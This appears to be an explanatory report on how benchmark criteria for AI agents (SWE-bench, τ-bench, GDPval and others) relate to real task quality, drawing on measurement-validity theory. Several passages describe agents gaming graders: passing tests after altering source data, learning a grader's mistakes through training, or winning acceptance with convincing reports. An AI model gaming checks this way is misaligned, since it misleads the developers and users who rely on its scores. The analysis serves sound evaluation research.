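# How well engineer-designed evaluation criteria for AI agents capture real task quality

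## How an AI agent's work is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a shop's order records. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with criteria the agent's work must meet to earn credit. Companies report the scores when they release a model, use them to choose between models, and increasingly train models on them.

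The engineers who build AI agents or benchmarks write most of the criteria used to score the agents' work. A criterion may be a software test, a target state for a database, a checklist item or an instruction to another language model to grade the work. The people who do this kind of work, use it or are affected by it have their own standards for it, and whether a good score means the work meets those standards depends first on what the scoring procedure checks.

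### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that fit most benchmarks. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at a task. During a trial, the agent calls tools, which are functions such as reading a file or cancelling an order, and these calls can change the environment.

A trial produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the complete record of messages, tool calls, results and reasoning, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight. That message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

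A grader turns the transcript, the outcome or both into a score. The model needs a scaffold, the software that passes it instructions and connects it to its tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one coding scaffold whose file viewer shows only 100 lines at a time. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when a leaderboard lists only the model.

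Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators run several trials per task and report a pass rate, the share of trials that succeed. Two other measures build on it. The probability that at least one of k trials succeeds is pass@k. The probability that all k succeed is pass^k, a measure that comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

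pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k about 42%. Which one to report depends on the use. A programmer can discard two bad suggestions and keep the good one, but a customer who contacts an airline needs the agent to get it right the first time. Pass^k can also distinguish between agents with the same pass rate. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves each task half the time both have a pass rate of 50%, but at k = 3 their pass^k scores are 50% and 12.5%.

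### What each grader inspects

Graders differ mainly in which part of the trial they have access to.

| Way of grading | What it inspects | What it compares the work with |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | How a program behaves when it runs | Expected results written into the tests |
| End-state comparison | Records in the environment after the agent stops | A target state, or conditions on that state |
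| Rubric | The product, the transcript or both, one criterion at a time | A written list of criteria, usually with weights |
| Automated judge | Whatever the engineer puts into the judge's prompt | Instructions in the prompt, sometimes with a reference solution |
| Human comparison | Usually the finished products, side by side | Each other, or a product made by a person |

These methods overlap in practice. A person or a model has to apply a rubric, and an automated judge (a language model prompted to grade) often works from one. The middle column still matters, because a method can't detect problems in what it doesn't examine. Test code gives the same result for a tidy program and an unreadable one if both behave alike. A database comparison doesn't detect a rude message. An automated judge whose prompt holds only the agent's closing message can't check the claim about the booked flight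 against the reservation table.

Human graders can consider more of an agent's work at once than tests can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contrasts test-based scoring with GDPval, a benchmark for which domain experts supply the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls GDPval's approach resource-intensive.

### Scoring a code fix: SWE-bench

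*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue", and contributors respond with a "pull request", a proposed set of changes. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

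The scoring criteria come from the same two test runs. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it become the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the problem is gone. Tests that passed both times become the pass-to-pass tests, which check whether anything else broke. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Project contributors, not the benchmark's builders, wrote or edited these tests for the project's own needs. The builders decided that passing them would count as solving the issue.

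OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a short example from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The contributor who fixed it added a test with one assertion: that `kernS`, given this text, returns the expression 2*x/(x-1). The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the test. When it submits a patch (a file that lists the lines to change), scoring goes as follows:

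1. The scoring software restores the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests and then applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, a script tries to repair its formatting. A second failure scores zero.
3. It runs the test files that the human contributor had edited, and not the project's whole collection of tests.
4. It looks up each fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the log. A missing test counts as a failure.
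5. If every one of these tests passes, the task counts as resolved.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In the sympy case, a patch that stops the crash but breaks one older test in the same file scores zero. Jimenez and colleagues call this result "Breaking Resolved" and name four other kinds of failure. These include "Partially Resolved", where the patch preserves old behaviour but passes only some of the new tests, and "Regression", where it fixes nothing and breaks something that used to work. An engineer would treat these results very differently, but they all count as zero in the benchmark score.

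SWE-bench Verified, described in a 2024 OpenAI post, is a subset of SWE-bench containing 500 tasks that professional developers screened. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew its support for the successor, SWE-bench Pro, which uses the same kind of scoring.

### Scoring a customer-service conversation: τ-bench

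Refunds and exchanges have no test suite, so Yao and colleagues at the customer-service AI company Sierra built two small simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools that read or change it, and a policy document that the agent must follow. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent does not see. Each task also has an annotation, hidden during the conversation, that specifies the correct final state of the database and any facts the agent must tell the customer.

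One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The annotation for this task contains one database change, the return of the bottle, and the two amounts.

When the conversation ends, the scoring software makes two checks. It compares the final database with the annotated one, and it searches the agent's messages for the required facts. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is the product:

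reward = (database matches) × (required facts stated).

Because the two factors are multiplied, an agent that processes the return correctly but leaves out one of the sums scores 0, as does an agent that quotes both sums but returns the wrong item. In another of the paper's cases, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants two items exchanged and the agent exchanges only one. Its reward is 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing.

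Comparing the outcome with a single target state works only if the request has one correct result. According to *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, the customer's instructions were carefully written to help ensure a single path to a solution. But *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, notes that some tasks in the revised original still have no solution or no single right answer.

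τ²-bench added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. The builders assembled these tasks from small parts. One function creates a fault by turning airplane mode on, another gives the remedy, and a third states a condition that must hold at the end, for example that the phone has service. The telecom tasks use only such end conditions, so any route to a working phone earns credit. The latest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* of March 2026, has a banking section with 698 internal documents for the agent to search, and there too success depends on the right changes to the database and not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

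### The choices an engineer makes

The designer of either procedure exercises discretion in advance, and the grader has none once the procedure runs. Designers have little settled practice to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST that sought comments until March 2026, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

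The choice of tasks largely determines what a score can measure. SWE-bench includes only issues whose fix came with a change to the tests, because it needs tests to score a solution. τ²-bench combines small parts into 2,285 possible telecom tasks and uses 114 of them, balanced by type of problem and number of steps. For a team starting to test its own product, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

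The engineer then picks the observable, the part of the trial that the grader will inspect. τ²-bench offers five options. A grader can compare the database, test conditions on the final state, look for required information in the messages, check a plain-language statement about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), or look for particular actions in the record. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the designer did not foresee, but its guide's sample refund task does require the agent to verify the customer's identity. A shop could reasonably insist on that step whatever the final database looks like.

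Thresholds, weights and partial credit determine how several observations are combined into one result. Anthropic describes a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it scores 0. With equal weights on the three steps, it scores 2/3. If the engineer gives the refund three times the weight of each other step, the score falls to 2/5. With a pass mark of 60%, the same work would pass under equal weights and fail under the other two rules.

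Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports both a strict database-match score for τ²-bench and the proportion of expected actions that the agent carried out. A shop can use the strict score to see how often the agent completed the whole job. The proportion is more useful to a developer who wants to know how close the failures came, but it can be fairly high even for an agent that rarely completes a task.

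### Why engineers prefer outcomes they can check

Jimenez and colleagues start from the problem of finding benchmark tasks that are hard to do but easy to verify. Coding tasks suit this well because running a test is far easier than writing the fix. Anthropic describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, and recommends it wherever possible. Automated judges handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive.

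The more trials a team runs, the more labor automated tests save compared with human review. Five trials on each of 500 tasks produce 2,500 pieces of work to grade. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each, grading one version of one agent would take 1,250 hours, and a team that changes its agent every week would have to repeat that weekly. Tests can grade the same work overnight on rented machines. They also apply the same conditions to this month's agent and last month's, which rules out shifts in a grader's mood as the reason for a change in the score.

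Automatic scoring is also useful for training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and it needs a reward for each of a very large number of attempts. A test suite or a database comparison can supply these rewards without a person judging each attempt. Barres and colleagues define their grader as a reward function that takes the state of the databases and the conversation and returns a number between 0 and 1. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains tool-using agents by reinforcement learning and measures them on both τ-bench and τ²-bench.

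All of these advantages come from fixing in advance a few conditions that a machine can check, and the score measures nothing else. A SWE-bench result does not depend on whether the project's maintainers could understand the patch or would want to maintain it for the next five years, and a τ-bench result does not depend on how long the customer had to wait or how the agent spoke to them. An agent could change an order without asking first and still leave the database exactly as the annotation requires. Yao and colleagues accept this limit and call a full reward "necessary but not sufficient" for success.

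## What task quality is and what a score must show

Whether a full τ-bench reward is enough for success depends on what success means, and people involved in the same task can define it differently. A shop manager, an experienced service clerk and the customer may disagree about whether the return of a water bottle was handled successfully.

### Four standards for one piece of work

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a seven-day meal plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The request sets limits of 1,800 kilocalories a day, 45 grams of carbohydrate per meal and 15 minutes of preparation. The agent can read the patient's medical record. It returns 21 meals, most of them tinned soups, ready meals and cured fish.

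The plan passes if it is judged by whether it follows the written request. Every meal is within the limits, and a short program could confirm this by adding up the figures.

A competent dietitian would not accept the plan. The patient's record shows that he or she also has high blood pressure, and the plan contains far more salt than the dietitian would allow. The request didn't mention salt, but she would expect a colleague to think of it.

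However, the patient benefits. He has never cooked much, he likes the food and he keeps to the plan. Within a month his blood sugar after meals has come down.

Over several years the salt raises his blood pressure further, and he has a stroke. We know the cause because this case is invented, but with a real patient nobody could be sure how much the soup contributed. That is one reason people so rarely grade work by its later consequences.

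The dietitian's objection turned out to be a good forecast because professional rules about salt come from studies of what happened to earlier patients. But a plan can also meet her standard and fail the patient's. She might be completely satisfied with a plan that requires fresh vegetables and 40 minutes of cooking a day, and he might give it up within a few days.

The doctor could have added a salt limit to the request, and then the program would have caught the problem. But that wouldn't help with the next requirement that nobody thought to write down, and part of a practitioner's competence is noticing what a request leaves out. Conformity is the only one of the four standards that a machine can easily check on the day the agent finishes, so engineer-designed criteria tend to measure conformity. Anyone who claims that a good score means good work has to specify which standard they mean.

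### From a vague idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level framework from political science to describe how a measurement is made. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term such as "a good diet plan". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. The *measurement instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, such as a program, a rubric or instructions for human graders. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

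Four activities connect these levels. In systematization, people settle on a definition and list the observable signs, called indicators, that they will record. For the diet plan, these might be carbohydrate per meal, salt per day, conflicts with the patient's other conditions and whether he can afford the food. They also decide how the indicators combine, such as whether low carbohydrate can make up for high salt. In operationalization, they turn the definition into an instrument, and in application, they run the instrument on a sample of plans. In interrogation, they examine whether the numbers measure what they defined, and they may then revise the instrument or the definition.

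Wallach and colleagues discuss a different example, measuring how much text in a model's output demeans social groups. Evaluators could define demeaning text by a list of language patterns, such as likening a group to animals, and have people count them. Members of the groups might then object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", a pattern they know well. Counting more carefully wouldn't fix that omission, because the problem is in the definition.

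Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often build an instrument from a vague concept without first defining the concept. They still make the choices a definition would involve, but they make them in code or a scoring rule, where people outside the field find it hard to dispute them. An engineer who writes a program that adds up only carbohydrate has decided, perhaps without noticing, that salt doesn't count. A dietitian could quickly have spotted the omission in a one-page definition, but she is unlikely to find it by reading the code.

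Task quality may also have several reasonable definitions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. One test is unlikely to serve both a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare it with human thinking.

### Reliability

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result. A measurement can be repeated with a new run, a new set of tasks or a new grader, and a score can be steady across one of these but not another.

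An average over many tasks can be very reliable even when the verdict on a single task is not. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict under all three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. But when the tasks for each measured skill were split into two halves and the results compared, the reliability was 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

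A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The program that adds up carbohydrate returns the same total every time, but it doesn't measure salt. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about human and automated graders. If a simulated customer behaves unlike real customers, graders may agree perfectly about the resulting conversations, but their agreement is not evidence of how the agent would do with real customers.

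### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning and the actions based on it, not of the test itself. For example, a SWE-bench result may be good evidence that an agent can make failing tests pass in Python projects but poor evidence that it could replace a maintainer.

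The main distinctions come from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A test has *content validity* if its items are a proper sample of the activity that matters. To establish this, the tester defines the whole range of that activity and samples from it systematically. For a customer-service agent, the tester would start with a record of why customers contact the shop. If a fifth of them dispute a charge and no task involves a disputed charge, the score doesn't reflect how well the agent does that fifth of the work.

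A grader can also fail to check part of what a task requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, that tells the agent to upload a file of user records to cloud storage. Six tests check, among other things, that the agent's script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place. None compares the uploaded records with the originals, so invented records would pass. Hua and colleagues audited all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. Adding one check to the upload task caught three altered scripts that had passed all six tests.

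*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks doesn't care about blocks, only about whether the result predicts something useful. To study it for customer-service agents, a company could compare their benchmark scores with the share of customers who had to call again within a month. (Cronbach and Meehl call such an outcome the "criterion", which is not the same as a grading criterion.)

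Messick describes two further kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means a score agrees with other measures of the same quality. If two teams independently build tests of flight booking, agents that do well on one should do well on the other. *Discriminant validity* means the score is distinct from measures of other things. If booking scores rose and fell exactly with scores on a test of formatting tool calls correctly, the booking test might be measuring little more than formatting.

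Messick also names two faults that can distort a score, and a single benchmark can have both. The test may leave out part of the quality, as the carbohydrate program leaves out salt, or something irrelevant may affect the result. For example, a coding scaffold that shows only 100 lines of a file at a time can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to programming skill, and a leaked solution makes it easier.

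Many tasks have no perfect standard to check the score against. Dietitians disagree with one another, a patient's satisfaction covers only part of the matter, and the consequences take time to appear. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about *construct validity* for cases where a test is supposed to measure a quality that no available outcome fully captures. Such cases require several kinds of evidence, and a disappointing result is hard to interpret. If two supposed measures of the same quality disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the concept of the quality.

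Engineers can argue that automated criteria that begin as a stand-in for expert judgement might in time become better than the experts. People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, and later they trusted it more than touch. Besides this agreement, Cronbach and Meehl list three other things in the thermometer's favour: different observers got the same reading, it revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and eventually a physical theory explained why it worked. An automated grader can often give consistent readings from the start, but it takes research to show that it agrees with experts, reveals regularities and has a theory to explain why it works.

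### What studies of benchmarks have found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark builders do that research. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

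The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims. About 78% gave a definition, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a stated and widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference, and 13% used human ratings. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

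Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. That figure is generous because it includes articles that only argued that their design was closer to what users want. About 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

The review has weaknesses. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it covers language models in general, so its percentages may not hold for today's agent benchmarks. It is better evidence about common practice in the field than about any particular score.

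Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. Seventeen covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on output format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

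If the labels were right, benchmarks with the same label should agree with each other more than with other benchmarks. Among the capability benchmarks, those with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label, though summarization was an exception. For example, tests of reasoning ranked models about as similarly to tests of knowledge as to other tests of reasoning, so the two labels didn't mark separate abilities. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, agreement was often weak and sometimes close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks were badly constructed, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

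One widely reported bias measure, the accuracy score of a benchmark called BBQ, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John both often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, which may explain why the score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks.

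Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers grouped scoring formats only into automated judging and everything else, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526, and measuring the same concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

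Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, to limit the cost, so none of these 56 benchmarks involved an agent acting over many steps. Agent benchmarks still carry the general risk that some of what looks like a difference in ability may come from the grader that the engineer chose. The method could also support a benchmark's design. For example, it clearly separated tests of refusing harmful requests from tests of refusing harmless ones, as the builders of the second kind had intended.

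### Four premises between a score and good work

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validity as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). In their version, a researcher states the conclusion they want to draw, lists the conditions under which it would follow, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge because the argument fails if any one step fails.

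For AI agents, the argument from a good score to good work has four premises:

1. The tasks represent the work.
2. A pass means that the agent did the stated task.
3. Work that meets the criteria satisfies practitioners and users.
4. The link between score and quality survives training, selection and actual use.

Each can fail while the other three hold. Suppose an engineer builds a benchmark of 100 invented patients and a program that checks each meal plan against the doctor's limits. An agent's plans pass for 95 of the patients, and a clinic concludes that the agent writes good meal plans.

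The tasks would not represent the clinic's work if all 100 patients in them had only diabetes, while most of its real patients had two or three conditions. The score might be accurate for simple cases, but the clinic would learn little from it about how well the agent handles its own patients.

If the program only read the carbohydrate figures that the agent wrote beside each meal and never looked up the food, a pass would not mean that the agent did the task. An agent that wrote "40 grams" next to a large plate of pasta would pass. A false pass like this happens when the grader accepts bad work. The grader can also produce a false fail by rejecting good work, for instance if the program rejected a correct plan because it gave the energy in kilojoules.

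The third premise fails in the salty soup example. The tasks are realistic, the program is accurate, and the plan does what the doctor asked, but the dietitian won't sign it. The premise mentions both practitioners and users because work that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

The fourth premise concerns whether the first three, even if true on the day of the test, remain true after someone starts to rely on the score. If the developer trains the next version of the agent on the same program, the agent may learn to meet the limits with portions that the program accepts but that are too small for a hungry patient. The clinic may also give the agent incomplete records, which the benchmark never did.

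Evidence for one premise can't make up for a lack of evidence for another, and losses that each look tolerable can together produce a poor measurement. In Caban's example, an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity when its builders generate the tasks, 20% when they simulate the users and 25% in grading keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. He offers this as a rough bound, not a theorem, and real losses may overlap or partly cancel.

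Evaluators seldom provide evidence for every step of the argument, and some acknowledge this. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of AI agents, sets out Kane's steps from scoring to final decision but provides evidence for only parts of the first two.

The block test predicts job performance without resembling the job, and a benchmark with odd tasks and crude grading could do the same. If a company had shown over many agents that those with high scores also got good results for its customers, it would not need to establish the first three premises separately. But it would need data on those results, and it would still depend on the fourth premise, because a relationship observed among last year's agents may not hold for agents trained on the benchmark this year.

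A weaker claim can rest on fewer of the four premises. The claim that an agent passed 95 of 100 checks needs none of them. The claim that it keeps to a doctor's written limits for patients who have only diabetes needs the first two, plus some confidence that the agent hasn't been trained to beat the checker.

### Does a benchmark only need to rank agents?

Many engineers would reply that this standard is too strict, because they use benchmarks to decide which of several models is better. A ruler that reads two centimetres short still ranks people correctly by height. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark built on library-catalogue tasks, states that the order of the models can be useful even if their scores don't carry over to other data.

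The best evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that guided research on image recognition for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt it with new photographs, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but their order stayed the same. In another study, the ImageNet ranking of 16 models carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the absolute scores are a poor guide to performance elsewhere but the rankings are a fairly good one.

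A ranking needs less from each premise. Errors that affect all agents equally cancel out, so a grader may be too strict or too lenient without changing the order. Errors that favour some agents over others can change it. Suppose agent A really completes 60% of its tasks and agent B 55%. The grader accepts all the good work, but it also accepts 5% of A's failures and 25% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing reports. A then scores 62% and B about 66%, so the worse agent ranks first. A ranking therefore still depends on a weaker form of the second premise, that the grader's errors don't depend on which agent did the work.

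The first premise is also still needed, because models have to rank in the same order on the test tasks as on the real ones. This held for ImageNet but doesn't always hold for language models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top threes had little overlap. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports cases where different test questions on the same topic reversed the order of models.

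With agents, the scaffold adds a further complication. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. In simplified notation, for a ranking of models it is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)),

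where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the part that depends on which model meets which task, S the part that depends on which model runs in which scaffold, and E everything left over. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but leaves S/s where it was. If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, the reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

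Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by less than 0.1. A company can therefore expect a system's leaderboard ranking to be repeatable if it will use exactly that system, but often can't if it plans to put the same model into its own scaffold.

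The third premise matters whenever agents differ in something the criteria ignore. The dietitian would rank the agents much as the program does if those that meet the carbohydrate limit most often also limit salt, but she might reverse the order if they meet it by relying on processed food. A milder problem appeared with ImageNet, where the differences between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels for a picture. Part of the better models' apparent advantage had therefore come from matching the original labels.

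On the fourth premise, ImageNet rankings held up through years of heavy use, which is evidence that selection does not always spoil a benchmark. But researchers using ImageNet were choosing between image classifiers. An agent trained directly on a grader's verdicts has far more opportunity to learn that grader's mistakes, and it may outrank a better agent as a result.

A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best agent is good enough. Branford and Kraft cite a scheme that divides evaluations by purpose and treats choosing a model and judging whether it is ready for use as separate tasks, with different people responsible for each. If a clinic compares ten agents, one will always come out on top, but before giving that agent's meal plans to patients, the clinic needs to know how many of the plans a dietitian would have rejected.

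## Do benchmark tasks represent real work?

Evaluators need a description of real work from outside the benchmark to judge whether its tasks represent that work. The US Department of Labor maintains one, the O\*NET database, which lists the tasks, skills and activities of about a thousand occupations. Researchers now use it to compare agent benchmark tasks with what people do in their jobs.

### Which occupations the tasks come from

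The broadest comparison, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. The researchers used a language model to place tasks in a hierarchy of occupations and a hierarchy of skills, based on the task instructions. Because many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, they sampled each one in small batches until new batches added few new occupations or skills, which gave them 10,288 tasks. They checked the model's classifications of 90 tasks against the judgement of two human annotators and found about 90% agreement. They then compared the distribution of tasks with employment and wages in 1,016 occupations.

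Most of the tasks are in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Other fields get little attention, even where people do most of the work on a computer. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%. The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of skills, mainly getting information and working with computers. Very little in them involves dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

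Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience. Benchmark builders favour fields where they can easily write down the task and verify the result, as SWE-bench's builders did.

A skew across the whole field matters when a law firm reads the scores or when someone uses them to estimate how much of the economy agents could handle, but it doesn't harm a software company that wants a coding agent. The percentages are rough because the researchers sampled tasks to preserve variety, not proportions. They also counted only nine of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that keeps most of its projects private. A task can also belong to the right occupation without resembling the job. In this sample, 27% of tasks needed only one skill.

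### Choosing tasks that a program can check

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to fix the coverage problem. They sorted digital occupations into 55 fields and found that 16 earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of them. More than 250 experts helped build the new benchmark, which covers all 55. In June 2026 it had 1,490 task instances, including 323 that still awaited a final check. Some instances are variants of one job, such as 18 workpieces for the same machining task, so the number of distinct jobs is smaller.

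A task has to pass through five stages. Committees of practitioners recruit specialists, who submit projects that took them days or weeks of professional work. Reviewers accept each proposal or send it back for revision, much as they would a conference paper. Engineers then build the task and its scoring code and try it out. Finally, a committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient.

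The builders require every task to have a result that a program can check, or at least a clear rubric tied to something observable. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives no objective target. They accept a request to rebuild an existing game in a named piece of software, because a program can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original's. The second task tests whether an agent can operate the software and build something large without errors, but not whether it can think of a game worth playing, which is what a client would usually want from a game designer. A benchmark can therefore cover every occupation and still sample mainly the work that already has a right answer.

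The builders also exclude small jobs, such as applying a colour filter to a video. The best agent in the paper, OpenAI's Codex running the GPT-5.5 model, earned full credit on 24% of the public tasks. Because those tasks are long projects, that figure is little evidence of how well agents handle the short jobs that fill much of an ordinary working day.

### Where three benchmarks get their tasks

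*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, compares three benchmarks of paid work outside programming. The benchmarks obtain their tasks in different ways.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used national statistics to choose which occupations to test. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each of the resulting 44 occupations, drawing on their own past work. Other experts reviewed the tasks and rated their representativeness 4.4 out of 5 on average. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks look familiar to people in the field, but a familiar task may still be a small part of the job. The 220 public tasks involve 26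 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of 1,470 more specific tasks. The team also left out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, at an average of $41 each, and added some from elsewhere. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The average project took 29 hours, which matches the average for a random sample of Upwork jobs.

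The benchmark includes only some kinds of real projects. The researchers ruled out 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work at the start. They excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because reviewers couldn't easily inspect it in a web viewer. They also dropped projects that needed contact with the client or a team. Of the 550 projects they collected, they kept 240, in 23 categories. Brand and Burnham point out that the benchmark is weighted towards multimedia work, such as animation and product design, because reviewers have to inspect the results by eye or ear.

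*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the recruitment company Mercor, bases its tasks on simulated client projects. Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner or associate and spent five to ten days on a project, with one expert playing the customer. They exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each, and experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files.

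While writing the tasks, the experts could see how leading agents answered and make the tasks harder. This helps separate strong agents from weak ones, but it also means the tasks aren't a random sample of a banker's assignments. An agent that passes 30% of the tasks could do much more, or possibly less, than 30% of those assignments.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
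| Origin of tasks | Experts' past work, rewritten as tasks | Completed freelance projects | Simulated client projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | About 2 hours |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

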